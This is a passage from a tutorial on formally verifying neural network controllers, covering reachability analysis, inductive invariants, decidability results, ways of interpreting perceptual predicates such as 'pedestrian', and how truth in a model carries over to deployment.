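The order of the quantifiers matters for reach properties. Suppose the goal is to be between 3 and 4 metres from the wall, and each move halves the distance to the 2-metre line. Every run that starts between 3 and 10 metres from the wall reaches the goal at some time, but no single time works for all of them. At the start some runs are at 10 metres, and after one move the run that began at 3 metres is already at 2.5. A tool that computes one set of states for each step can most easily check whether a single time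 works for every start. It may therefore fail to prove a reach property that holds, because the property only requires that each start have its own time.

These computed sets normally have to be larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow with every step. Suppose each step turns a square set of states by 45 degrees and the tool encloses the result in an upright box. The box is √2 times as wide as the square, and it becomes the input of the next step. After eight steps the original square is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide. If such a box contains an unsafe state, the tool can draw no conclusion.

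CLIPPER, the algorithm in *Closing the Loop*, reduces this growth by carrying linear bounds through the physics and the network together over many steps. When the bounds are too loose, it can fix a ReLU as on or off, as verifiers for single networks do, or split the range of a state in the middle of the run. Akinwande and colleagues tested it on 12 tasks from a 2025 competition. The specification holds in eight of them, and CLIPPER proved six of these. It also computed the reachable states in the four tasks with false specifications, which brought its total to 10. CORA, the next best tool, managed eight. Here are the times in seconds for some of the tasks with true specifications:

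| Task | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | no result | 20.0 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | no result |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no result | no result | no result |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | no result | no result | no result |

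CORA was faster on the unicycle and navigation tasks, probably because their states rotate and CLIPPER encloses them in boxes aligned with the axes. All the tools analysed discrete-time versions, so none of these proofs covers what happens between steps.

The analysis can also run backwards from the unsafe states or the goal, as in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026). To prove that runs avoid the unsafe states, we need the set of all states from which some disturbance leads there (∃ε). An approximation of this set may include extra states but must not omit any. To prove that runs reach a goal, we need states from which every disturbance leads there (∀ε), so an approximation may omit some of these states but must not include any others.

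An unrolled proof covers only the steps up to T, however good the approximation. For example, a proof that a car keeps its distance for 50 steps does not show that it does so at step 51.

### Inductive invariants

An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains the starting states and that no single step can leave. If it contains no unsafe state, every run is safe, however long it lasts. With J(x) for "x is in the set", three sentences express these conditions:

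- ∀x (Start(x) → J(x))
- ∀x (J(x) → J(s(x)))
- ∀x (J(x) → Safe(x))

For the robot, let J be the range from 2 to 10 metres. The safety sentence from the beginning, that every start in this range leads to a next distance of at least 2 metres, is half of the second condition. The other half is that the next distance is at most 10 metres, which holds because the robot never moves backwards. The robot starts in the range, and if it is in the range after n moves, it is also there after n + 1 moves, so by induction it is in the range after any number of moves.

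The induction takes place outside the logic. Linear real arithmetic has variables for distances, but it can't define the set of whole numbers, so it can't express "after any number of moves". A verifier can check the three sentences, and a person or a proof assistant then adds the induction.

The set of safe states is often not an invariant. A car 1 metre behind another is not touching it, but if it is closing fast, no braking will prevent a crash. With closing speed v and maximum braking b, a car that brakes without delay needs v²/(2b) metres to avoid a collision. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 metres. An invariant for the car must exclude all states with less room than this. Finding a suitable set is usually the hard part, and in this example the v² term also puts the condition outside linear real arithmetic.

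Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, built such a proof for a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that damages the kidneys at high concentrations. Every 12 hours the network chooses a dose from the patient's current drug concentration c, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. In the model, a dose's contribution to the concentration rises to a peak and then falls. The time of the peak does not depend on the size of the dose, so the height of the peak is a constant K times the dose. With f(c) for the dose and L for the safe limit, the one-step condition is

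∀c (c ≤ L → c + K·f(c) ≤ L)

This is linear, so the verifier Marabou can check it, but K contains exponentials, which Sirman and colleagues had to replace with conservative rational bounds. They then used the proof assistant Rocq to show, by induction on the number of doses, that the concentration never exceeds L. The induction requires the interval between doses to be long enough for the previous dose to have peaked, so that what remains of it can only decline.

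Rocq accepts the answer from the verifier, Marabou, as an axiom, so an error in Marabou would invalidate the whole proof. The theorem covers only overdoses, so a network that never gave any drug would satisfy it. The model treats the body as a single volume, and the network learned from synthetic data.

Barrier certificates describe an invariant with a function. A barrier function B is at most 0 on all starting states and positive on all unsafe states, and no step leads from a state where B is at most 0 to one where it is positive. The states where B is at most 0 then form an inductive invariant. For the robot, B(x) = 2 − x works, because each move from a distance of at least 2 metres halves B, which therefore stays at most 0. Researchers also train neural networks to serve as barrier functions, but those networks then need verifying too.

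Before choosing a controller, an engineer may want to know from which states some controller could succeed. The second condition then becomes ∀x (J(x) → ∃a J(t(x, a))), where t(x, a) is the state that follows x after action a. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) approximates the largest such set from the inside and from the outside, for systems in which a neural network corrects an engineer's model of the physics. The method searches a finite number of representative actions instead of infinitely many.

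### VerSAILLE

If engineers retrain a controller, they have to check the one-step condition again, but they can reuse the rest of the argument. Suppose we prove once that the robot stays safe as long as it always travels between 0 and x − 2 metres. Any controller is then safe if it satisfies

∀x ((2 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 10) → (0 ≤ u(x) ∧ u(x) ≤ x − 2))

The rule about permitted travel is a control envelope, which describes all the allowed actions and leaves open which one to take. A network can choose among them, for instance to save energy.

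Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, introduced a general method of this kind, VerSAILLE, in 2024. It starts from an envelope that somebody has proved safe in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that combine computation with motion described by differential equations. The proved formula has the form

start → [(control; motion)*] safe

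The star stands for any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean that "safe" holds after every possible execution. This logic therefore handles the induction and also covers the moments between control steps.

A tool called ModelPlex then converts the envelope into a formula that relates each state to the actions allowed there and contains no loops or differential equations. The sentence about the network is "if the state is in the invariant, the network's action satisfies this formula". Teuber and colleagues prove that if this sentence is true, the system with the network in place of the envelope is safe for an unlimited time. If the sentence is false, the network sometimes chooses an action the envelope doesn't allow, but the system may still be safe because the envelope may be stricter than necessary.

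These sentences often contain products such as v², which standard verifiers can't process. A second algorithm, Mosaic, encloses the curved conditions between straight lines, passes the linear queries to a standard verifier, and checks any region of apparent counterexamples against the original conditions. It also groups the queries by input region. For the aircraft example below, a simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

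Teuber and colleagues applied the method to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. They checked eight networks of 270 ReLUs each, one for each previous advisory. For encounters with aircraft in level flight, they proved that the networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe. Listing all the counterexample regions took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network and produced up to 49,428 regions. In one counterexample, the aircraft had been told to climb, the network then advised it to descend, and a near collision followed six seconds later. When the other aircraft could also climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples even for the two networks that were safe when it flew level.

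In another test, a network steered an airship in random wind. It performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input range, because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail. The aircraft networks had 270 ReLUs and were the largest that the team had verified. In similar settings, barrier certificates had until then worked only for networks of up to about 30 neurons.

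### Adding time to the domain

We can also bring the number of moves into the structure. The real numbers already include the whole numbers, so we add a relation symbol Z that is true of exactly these, and a function symbol d, where d(n, x) is the robot's distance after n moves from x. (When n is negative or not a whole number, we can let d(n, x) be x.) The sentence

∀n ∀x ((Z(n) ∧ 0 ≤ n ∧ 2 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 10) → 2 ≤ d(n, x))

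then covers runs of every length. Tarski's clauses apply to it as to any other sentence, and it is true.

Whether an algorithm can decide such sentences depends on which symbols we combine. If the structure has only order, addition and Z, all its sentences are decidable, and *Expansions of the ordered additive group of real numbers* (2014) notes that researchers have used this in verification. Such a structure can describe a robot that starts 10 metres away and moves half a metre closer at every step, since its distance after n steps is 10 − 0.5·n. If we also allow multiplication of variables, the structure contains all of whole-number arithmetic. That arithmetic is undecidable because, as *Decidability of Univariate Real Algebra with Predicates for Rational and Integer Powers* (2015) recounts, no algorithm can tell for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers.

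Our robot fits into a structure between these two. Lou van den Dries showed that the real numbers with order, addition and multiplication remain decidable if we add a relation symbol P that is true of exactly the powers of two, including ½, ¼ and so on. In this structure, the distances that the robot visits from 10 metres are the numbers 2 + 8·p for which p is a power of two and at most 1. Safety is the sentence

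∀p ((P(p) ∧ p ≤ 1) → 2 ≤ 2 + 8·p)

*Quantifier elimination for the reals with a predicate for the powers of two* (Avigad and Yin, 2006) gives an explicit decision method. Its running time is bounded only by a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the length of the formula, even when there is just one "there exists" to eliminate. The approach also depends on this robot halving its distance to the 2-metre line at each step. A controller with a different factor would need a symbol for the powers of another number, and for most networks no formula of this kind describes the run.

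### Runs that no formula defines

A set of numbers is definable in a structure if some formula with one free variable is true of exactly its members. Over the real numbers with order, addition and multiplication, every definable set is a finite union of points and intervals. This follows from Tarski's quantifier elimination, which turns any formula about x into a combination of polynomial equations and inequalities. A nonzero polynomial has finitely many roots, so the formula can switch between true and false only finitely many times along the number line.

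The distances 10, 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on are not a finite union of points and intervals, because there are infinitely many of them and each has a gap on both sides. No formula therefore defines the set of distances that the robot visits from 10 metres. Adding the exponential function does not help, because definable sets of numbers are still finite unions of points and intervals. Alex Wilkie proved this, and Almagor, Chistikov and colleagues use his theorem in *O-Minimal Invariants for Linear Loops* (2018).

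We can still prove the run safe, because the range from 2 to 10 is definable and contains it. As Almagor and colleagues explain, the set of visited states is always an invariant but is of little use if we can't check whether it avoids the unsafe states. We therefore look for a larger set that is easier to describe.

The difficulty arises only for unlimited runs over the real numbers. Counting the start, the robot visits 21 distances in its first 20 moves, and a formula can list them. If the robot's distance is a 32-bit floating-point number, the run reaches exactly 2 metres after 26 moves and stays there, so the whole run has only 27 different distances.

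Logic textbooks often use a different argument to show that first-order logic cannot express "reachable in finitely many steps". Suppose a formula R(a, b) meant this in every structure with a step function s. Consider the sentences R(a, b), b ≠ a, b ≠ s(a), b ≠ s(s(a)) and so on. Any finite set of these sentences is true in some structure, because b can be more steps from a than the set rules out. By the compactness theorem, there is then a structure in which all the sentences are true. In that structure, R(a, b) holds but b cannot be reached from a in any finite number of steps, which contradicts the assumption about R.

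The compactness argument shows that no single formula works in every structure, but a formula can still work in a particular one. For example, in the natural numbers with addition and s(n) = n + 2, the formula ∃m (n = m + m) defines the numbers reachable from 0, which are the even numbers. So we needed the fact about finite unions to show that the robot's run is not definable over the real numbers.

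### Safe runs without a definable invariant

Some runs are safe even though no definable invariant proves it. Suppose a vehicle starts at (1, 0) and moves around a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, with each step taking it from (x, y) to ((3x − 4y)/5, (4x + 3y)/5). Each step is a turn of about 53.13 degrees, and the exact angle is not a rational fraction of a full circle. An obstacle occupies the single point (0, 1), a quarter of the way round. The vehicle never hits it, because if n steps took it there, 4n steps would return it to (1, 0), and the angle would then be a rational fraction of a full circle.

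Suppose a definable invariant contained the start but not the obstacle. It would have to contain every point the vehicle visits and exclude every point from which repeated turns lead to the obstacle. Every arc of the circle contains points of both kinds. But a definable subset of the circle consists of finitely many points and arcs, so it can't include some points and exclude others in every arc.

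The vehicle comes arbitrarily close to the obstacle, so no engineer would call this run safe. A margin removes the problem, at least for linear systems, in which each component of the next state is a sum of multiples of the current components. According to *Verification of Linear Dynamical Systems via O-Minimality of the Real Numbers* (2024), a definable invariant exists if all runs that begin within some fixed distance of the starting set avoid the unsafe states forever.

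Karimov, Kelmendi and colleagues (2022) report in *What's Decidable about Discrete Linear Dynamical Systems?* that, for linear systems with a single starting point, an algorithm can determine whether a definable invariant exists and construct one if it does. Deciding directly whether the run is safe can be harder. In 2022, finding an algorithm to decide whether such a run always stays on one side of a given plane was a longstanding open problem. With a whole set of starting points, some questions become undecidable, such as whether any of the runs hits a given plane at least a specified number of times, for example twelve.

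### Repeated neural networks

ReLUs make the question harder still. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study networks with at most four neurons in each layer, which take four numbers between 0 and 1 and return four such numbers. The output becomes the next input. Given a box of starting states and a box of target states, the question is whether some run from the first reaches the second:

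| Limit on the number of steps | Complexity of reaching the target |
|---|---|
| written as tally marks | NP-complete |
| written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| none | undecidable |

NEXP is another name for NEXPTIME. The notation for the step limit matters because a limit of a million takes a million tally marks but only 20 binary digits, so a short binary input can specify an enormous number of steps.

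If the target is the set of unsafe states, the system is safe when no run reaches it. Without a limit on the number of steps, a search can in principle confirm every unsafe case by finding a run that does, but no algorithm can confirm all the safe cases.

The proof turns a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, into a network that simulates it step by step. A tape of zeros and ones is encoded as a single number in base 4, with the digit 1 for each zero and 3 for each one, so the tape 01 becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 0.4375. These digits leave a gap between the numbers for tapes that start with zero and those that start with one, so a few ReLUs can tell them apart. Binary leaves no such gap, because 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number, so no continuous function can read off the first digit.

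Two of the network's four numbers hold the tape to the left and right of the machine's position, and the second also holds the machine's internal state. The third is working space. The fourth is an error flag, needed because a box of starting states also contains numbers with invalid digits, which don't represent any tape. If the network reads an invalid digit, the flag becomes positive and never returns to 0. The target box requires a flag of 0, so only genuine computations can reach it.

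The result also implies that some safe networks have no definable inductive invariant. For any formula proposed as an invariant, the three conditions are sentences about the real numbers with addition and multiplication, so Tarski's method can decide them. A program could therefore test all formulas one by one while also searching for a run that reaches the target. If every safe network had a definable invariant, one of the two searches would always succeed, and the program would decide the undecidable problem, which is a contradiction.

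This doesn't rule out a proof for a particular network. The undecidability also depends on exact real numbers. A machine whose state is four 32-bit numbers has at most 2¹²⁸ states, so every run eventually repeats itself, and a program could in principle check every run.

The computation needed for verification grows with the number of steps, even if the network is kept narrow. The networks in the proof are unusual, though, because they multiply one of their numbers by 4 whenever the simulated machine moves along its tape, so tiny differences between two states grow quickly. Under the robot's controller, each move halves the difference between two starting distances of more than 2 metres. Bournez and colleagues believe that the harder cases disappear for networks that never increase the distance between two states, but they leave this as an open problem.

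## Giving meaning to symbols such as "pedestrian" and "stop sign"

Every safety condition so far has compared numbers, as in 2 ≤ x − u(x). Tarski's clause for atomic formulas settles such a comparison by using the relation that ≤ denotes, and nobody disputes which relation that is. Now suppose a car must brake whenever there is a pedestrian ahead, and its controller receives only camera images:

∀x (Pedestrian(x) → Brake(u(x)))

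Here x is the list of an image's pixel values. As before, an image satisfies Pedestrian(x) exactly when it belongs to the set that the symbol Pedestrian denotes, and somebody has to choose that set.

There are about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible 32 × 32 greyscale images with 256 brightness levels, so nobody can list the ones that show pedestrians. Writing a formula that picks them out is no easier. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that a formula for "stop sign" would have to describe, in terms of pixels, every position, shape and orientation a sign can have. Anyone who had such a formula could use it as a detector and would not need machine learning.

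An image may not determine whether it shows a pedestrian. A person at the roadside and a life-size photograph of that person on a bus can look the same to the camera, but only the person is a pedestrian. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that safety requirements concern objects and their positions over time rather than pixels. Researchers have tried several ways to connect pixels to objects.

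### Small changes around labelled images

One option is to start from images a₁, …, aₙ that people have labelled "pedestrian" and let Pedestrian(x) mean

|x − a₁| ≤ ε ∨ … ∨ |x − aₙ| ≤ ε

This is a formula of linear real arithmetic, so ordinary verifiers can handle it. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, it is the most common substitute for the set of inputs a network will receive in use, which usually has no precise definition. Training sets can contain hundreds of millions of images, too many to write into a specification, so the languages CAISAR and Vehicle let a specification refer to a separate data file.

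If the sentence is true, the car brakes for each of the labelled images and for every slightly altered version of them. This rules out failures caused by faint noise or slight tampering. It doesn't cover the same pedestrian one pixel further to the left, because the shift can change some pixels by far more than ε. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a pixel at the edge of a dark coat against a light wall might change from 0.2 to 0.8, while a typical ε is closer to 0.01.

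A larger ε can instead make the requirements contradictory. With ε = 0.5, the neighbourhood of every image contains the uniformly grey image whose pixels are all 0.5. That image would count both as a pedestrian and as an empty road, and no controller can both brake and drive on in response to the same image.

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) describes a method that splits a scene into objects, applies geometric transformations to each instead of altering pixels independently, and reassembles the image with bounds on every pixel. The safety sentence then covers every image that these transformations can produce. The experiments used standard simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Scenes in these tasks consist of a few simple shapes, but on a street nobody knows all the objects in advance.

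### A second network as the interpretation

Xie and colleagues let a second neural network, which they call a specification network, interpret the predicate. If F is the controller and G is a network trained to recognise stop signs, the requirement becomes

∀x (G(x) = yes → F(x) = decelerate)

If F and G are both ReLU networks, they translate into linear real arithmetic, so a verifier can check the sentence. Xie and colleagues needed only modest changes to the verifier Marabou. They recommend training G on different data from F, and preferably with a different architecture, to avoid shared errors. They also suggest that regulators or certification bodies could supply reference networks.

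Their experiments used small image classifiers instead of vehicle controllers. The networks had at most 35 neurons in each hidden layer, and the traffic signs were only 16 × 16 pixels. There were 2,200 verification tasks, covering ten classes of handwritten digits and ten of German traffic signs:

| Property | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| If G recognises class c, F outputs c | counterexamples, one timeout | proved in every case |
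| If the input resembles the training data and F picks class c, F is confident | counterexamples | counterexamples |
| F and G give nearly the same outputs | counterexamples | counterexamples |

Nobody had trained the networks to satisfy these properties, which explains the many counterexamples. Xie and colleagues believe that the first property held because the traffic signs were low resolution. A specification network that never recognised anything would also make that property true, so such a proof is informative only if G works on real signs.

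In the second property, G is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. It reproduces unfamiliar inputs badly, so a small error indicates that an input resembles the training data. When Xie and colleagues dropped the requirement that the error be small, the counterexamples were often random noise, and none looked like a digit from the dataset. The counterexamples they show with the requirement in place are recognisably closer to real digits, which makes them more useful for finding faults.

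The stop-sign sentence is about the images that G classifies as stop signs, however well the verifier works. If G fails to recognise a sign half covered in snow, the car can drive past it without violating the sentence. If G mistakes a red balloon for a stop sign, a car that correctly drives on violates the sentence. The most dangerous errors are those that F and G share, because the proof cannot be used to detect them. Engineers can measure G's accuracy on labelled images, but the limits of testing then apply to the meaning of the predicate.

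*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) argues that solver-based methods, including this one, cannot scale to large networks and high-dimensional inputs.

### Concepts from a vision-language model

Training a separate network for every predicate is laborious. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) instead takes the meanings of words such as "metallic" and "wheels" from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns each image or text into a list of 512 numbers. The strength of "metallic" in an image is the similarity between the image's list and the average list for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object".

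Their specification language compares how strongly concepts are present in an image. For example, a specification can require that wheels be more strongly present than ears whenever a classifier answers "truck". The definition of satisfaction explicitly includes a map that assigns each concept a function measuring its strength. This map is the interpretation of the concept symbols, and CLIP is only one possible choice.

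In this language, an image "contains wheels" if the concept "wheels" is stronger in it than every other concept on a list. In practice, the list holds only concepts considered irrelevant to the image. Adding a concept to the list can therefore make "contains wheels" false even if the image and the classifier stay the same.

Mangal and colleagues tested the interpretation on a dataset of 26,000 images in ten classes, in which people had marked 18 attributes. From these marks they derived 522 comparisons, such as "wheels over wings" for trucks. The comparisons for trucks held at consistently high rates on the test images, except those involving "text". For the formal verification, they used only comparisons that held for more than 95% of the training images.

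Verifying CLIP's image encoder together with the classifier would have required too much computation, so Mangal and colleagues learned a linear map from the classifier's internal representation to CLIP's. This left only linear constraints, which a solver handled in seconds. However, the map is imperfect. CLIP classified one image of a plane correctly from its own representation but as a "ship" from the mapped one, which was also the classifier's mistake. The interpretation used to check the classifier therefore partly reproduced the classifier's errors.

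### Perception as a separate component

Engineers can also avoid defining "pedestrian" in terms of pixels by splitting the system in two. A perception component reports objects and their positions, and a planner acts on the report. The requirement "If the report lists a pedestrian within 10 metres, the car brakes" is then about as easy to state as the robot's distance requirement. A proof of this requirement covers the planner but not pedestrians missing from the report.

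Zheng and colleagues want a report of a pedestrian to include, along with the label, the evidence for it, where and when it is valid, an estimate of its uncertainty, and the conditions under which the component is reliable. They also want the component to be able to report "unknown". Tarski's clauses have no third truth value, so "unknown" needs its own relation symbol, and the specification needs a rule for what the car does in that case. Even so, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the link between observations and symbols is often incomplete in open environments.

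### Verifying over generated images

Another approach uses a generative model, which produces images from a short list of numbers. A verifier that analyses the generator and the controller as a single network can cover every image the generator produces.

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) applied this idea to steering in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*. An autopilot drove a car around a simulated track while the simulator recorded camera images and steering actions. The researchers trained an autoencoder to compress each 80 × 64 pixel greyscale image into eight numbers, called latent variables. Its decoder, D, turns any eight such numbers into an image.

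To interpret "right-turn image", they took the latent variables of images associated with steering to the right and enclosed them in a convex region C. With positive steering values for right, the requirement on the controller F is

∀z (C(z) → F(D(z)) ≥ 0)

The variable z has eight components instead of 5,120, and most checks took less than a second. Two controllers satisfied all five specifications on ordinary images. With altered brightness or motion blur, 45 of 50 checks succeeded. One of the failures was the right-turn requirement itself, for one controller, when brightness varied between 50% and 150% of the original. (The tables mark success as "SAT", the opposite of what it means for a VNN-LIB query.)

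In the description of the data, the labels are the autopilot's actions, so a "right-turn image" is one that resembles those where the autopilot steered right, whether or not that was correct. However, the formula that selects these images uses the output of F, the controller under test. Under the formula's definition, the sentence comes close to requiring the controller to turn right wherever it turns right.

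The proof also covers only images that D can produce from C. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that the controller reacts almost identically to a real image and its reconstruction, and they aimed for a difference of about 1%. The difference can be measured on recorded images, but the proof does not show that it stays small on new ones.

The latent variables in this work have no fixed physical meaning, so it is hard to tell which driving conditions a region covers. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a generator g(s, z), where s is the physical state and z describes conditions such as lighting, each within a fixed range. The distance to an obstacle is part of s, so "There is an obstacle within 10 metres" is again a comparison of numbers. The difficulty is now in the interpretation of g.

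They studied a car that must stop before a stationary obstacle. They divided the starting states, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. For each cell, the verifier considered every image the generator could produce at every step, 20 times a second. An earlier method had left 3,868 cells undecided for an older greyscale generator. Here are the new results:

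| Generator | Similarity to real simulator images (1 = identical) | Cells proved safe | Cells with a collision | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, greyscale | 0.449 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| New, colour | 0.823 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Most of the collisions would happen with any controller. At the model's maximum braking of 7.93 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop, and nearly a third of all starting states leave too little room to stop.

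The complete result is for the generator that reproduces the scene less faithfully. The colour result is still a considerable advance, since the generator in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) produced only fairly low-resolution greyscale images. The colour result took 550 hours of GPU computation, and 1,822 of the undecided cells had not yet been analysed. It also used a simpler type of perception network than the original benchmark.

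"All images" always means all outputs of the generator. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), the generator produces only one image for each state, so "every image at 20 metres" is a single image. The generator with variable lighting covers many more, but none taken through a dirty lens or showing an obstacle of an unfamiliar shape. Akinwande and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the system with the generator in place of the camera. They trained the generator on simulated images, and no formal guarantee connects it to a real camera.

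### The embedding gap and Vehicle

The embedding gap exists even without a camera, because engineers think in metres or degrees while the network usually takes rescaled inputs without units. The interpretation of the controller symbol includes the translation between the two.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, illustrate it with a car on a straight road 6 metres wide in a shifting crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres. They proved in the proof assistant Agda, by induction over time, that the car never leaves the road if its controller u has one property. Let p be the current sensor reading and q the previous one, both measured from the centre of the road. Whenever both are between −3.25 and 3.25 metres, the controller must satisfy

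−1.25 < u(p, q) + 2p − q < 1.25

The controller's neural network, f, takes readings rescaled from the range −4 to 4 metres to the range 0 to 1. So u(p, q) = f(a, b), where a = (p + 4)/8 and b = (q + 4)/8. Substituting p = 8a − 4 and q = 8b − 4 turns the property into

2.75 < f(a, b) + 16a − 8b < 5.25

for all a and b between 0.09375 and 0.90625. A verifier can check this, but nobody would recognise the edge of a road in the number 0.90625.

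In the Vehicle language, users write the property in metres and define the rescaling alongside it. The compiler removes the variables in metres, partly by Fourier–Motzkin elimination, and produces one query for each of the two limits. If the verifier finds a counterexample, Vehicle translates it back into metres. Vehicle also turns the specification into an objective for training the network and a statement that users can import into Agda.

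Vehicle stores a hash of the network file, so the Agda proof stops working if someone retrains the network without verifying it again. Daggitt and colleagues have proved the translations for training and verification correct, but not the export to Agda. Vehicle does not extend what verifiers can decide. It rejects specifications with nonlinear constraints or alternating quantifiers and reports which part caused the problem.

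Sirman and colleagues used Vehicle for their antibiotic-dosing network. They stated the safety property in clinical units, and the specification loaded the scaling values from the training data.

A correct proof about f is of little use if the deployed software rescales differently. If it maps the range −5 to 5 metres to the range 0 to 1, a reading of 3 metres becomes 0.8, which the network learned to treat as 2.4 metres. The inequality about a and b is still true, but the car may steer too weakly near the edge of the road. Vehicle keeps the rescaling visible in the specification, but engineers must still ensure that the deployed software uses the same one.

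Some translations add inputs that mean nothing. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input that is either "yes", encoded as 0, or "no", encoded as 1. Requiring the input to be "0 or 1" makes verification slower, so specifications usually allow everything from 0 to 1. A proof for the whole range covers both answers, but a counterexample at 0.97 corresponds to neither.

The translation is a short formula for a measurement in metres, but for a camera it would have to describe how a street becomes an image, which generative models only approximate. Daggitt and colleagues note that Vehicle is not easy to apply to vision and language, which lack clear criteria for correctness.

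### "Harm" and "deception"

People can at least usually agree on whether a photograph shows a stop sign. For predicates such as "harm" and "deception", there is no such agreement to approximate. We can still write

∀x (Possible(x) → ¬Harm(x))

and the grammar accepts it as a sentence. In any structure that interprets both symbols it is either true or false, but different people would choose different structures.

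The antibiotic controller's safety guarantee depends on how "harm" is defined. If "harm" means exceeding the safe drug concentration, the proof shows that the controller never causes harm in the model. If "harm" also includes giving too little of the drug to treat a severe infection, the proof doesn't rule it out, because it covers only overdoses.

"Deception" is even harder to define. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that a shop is open when it is closed. This is deception if every false statement is deceptive, but if deception requires an intention to mislead, the answer depends on what, if anything, counts as an intention in a chatbot. A domain of numbers for the network's inputs, outputs and weights does not settle that, and researchers would have to defend any formula they used to pick out intentions.

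It is technically possible to interpret "harm" with a specification network or a CLIP-style score. Mangal and colleagues could check their interpretation of "wheels" against attributes that people had marked in the images. But if people disagree about whether an outcome is harmful, high accuracy on one group's labels shows only that the network has learned that group's view. A company or regulator can give the sentence a truth value by fixing a definition, but someone who rejects that definition can accept the whole proof and still deny that the system is harmless.

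## When truth in the model carries over to another structure

A proof about the robot shows that a sentence is true in one structure, the model M, in which distances are real numbers and the symbol u denotes exactly 0.5·ReLU(x − 2). A real robot's sensor may misread and its wheels may slip. To compare the model with the deployment world, the physical and social setting in which the controller runs, we can idealise that world as a second structure W with the same signature. We want to know which sentences that are true in M must also be true in W.

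Whether truth in M carries over to W depends on how the two match. Only measurement can show whether they match in a given way, and the match can change over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* gives the example of a structure built from the pigeons in a loft today, which does not contain the pigeons that will replace them tomorrow. Similarly, a model of a street built from this year's vehicles does not contain the ones that will replace them next year.

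### Isomorphic structures

An isomorphism pairs every element of one structure with exactly one element of the other and respects every symbol. A relation holds among elements exactly when it holds among their partners, a function gives partnered outputs for partnered inputs, and each constant names an element in one structure and its partner in the other.

Suppose M measures distances in metres and W measures them in centimetres. Each x in M then corresponds to 100x in W. The constant 2 denotes the element 200 in W, and u takes 600 to 200. This correspondence also preserves order, addition and multiplication by constants, so it is an isomorphism. If the signature also had a symbol for multiplying two variables, it would not be an isomorphism, because 2 · 3 = 6 but 200 · 300 is not 600.

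Isomorphic structures satisfy the same sentences. The proof is by induction on formulas, following Tarski's clauses. Each assignment in M corresponds to the assignment in W that gives every variable the partner of its value in M. These two assignments satisfy the same atomic formulas, by the definition of an isomorphism. If they agree on φ and on ψ, they also agree on ¬φ and on φ ∨ ψ. If φ is true in M when x has the value r, then φ is true in W when x has the partner of r as its value. Every element of W has a partner in M, so the converse also holds, and the assignments agree on ∃x φ.

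Structures can agree on every sentence without being isomorphic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *First-order Model Theory* describes a 1930 result of Tarski's identifying all the structures that agree with the real numbers on sentences about addition and multiplication. One of them contains only the real roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. It lacks π, but no sentence in this language is true in one structure and false in the other.

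No physical robot is isomorphic to its model, since every state and every step would have to match exactly. Weaker matches are more realistic, but they preserve the truth of fewer sentences.

### Removing cases and adding new ones

A substructure contains only part of the larger structure's domain, but every symbol keeps its meaning. A universal sentence consists of "for all" quantifiers followed by a quantifier-free condition. If it is true in a structure, it is also true in every substructure, because the condition holds for every element of the larger domain, including those that remain. An existential sentence has "there exists" quantifiers before the condition. If it is true in a substructure, it is also true in the larger structure, which still contains the elements that satisfy the condition.

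Consider a road with four possible states. The car drives freely (d), has a stalled lorry too close ahead to stop for (b), is in the escape lane (e), or has crashed (c). Next(x, y) means that y can follow x. The possible steps are from d to d or b, from b to e or c, and from e to d. Free is true only of d, Collision only of c, and Safe of the other three states. Two sentences are true on this road:

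- No crash from free driving: ∀x ∀y ((Free(x) ∧ Next(x, y)) → ¬Collision(y))
- Always a safe action: ∀x (Collision(x) ∨ ∃y (Next(x, y) ∧ Safe(y)))

Suppose roadworks close the escape lane, which removes e from the domain. Or suppose deer appear, which adds a state f (a collision with a deer) that can follow free driving.

| Road | No crash from free driving | Always a safe action |
|---|---|---|
| Original | true | true |
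| Escape lane closed | true | false |
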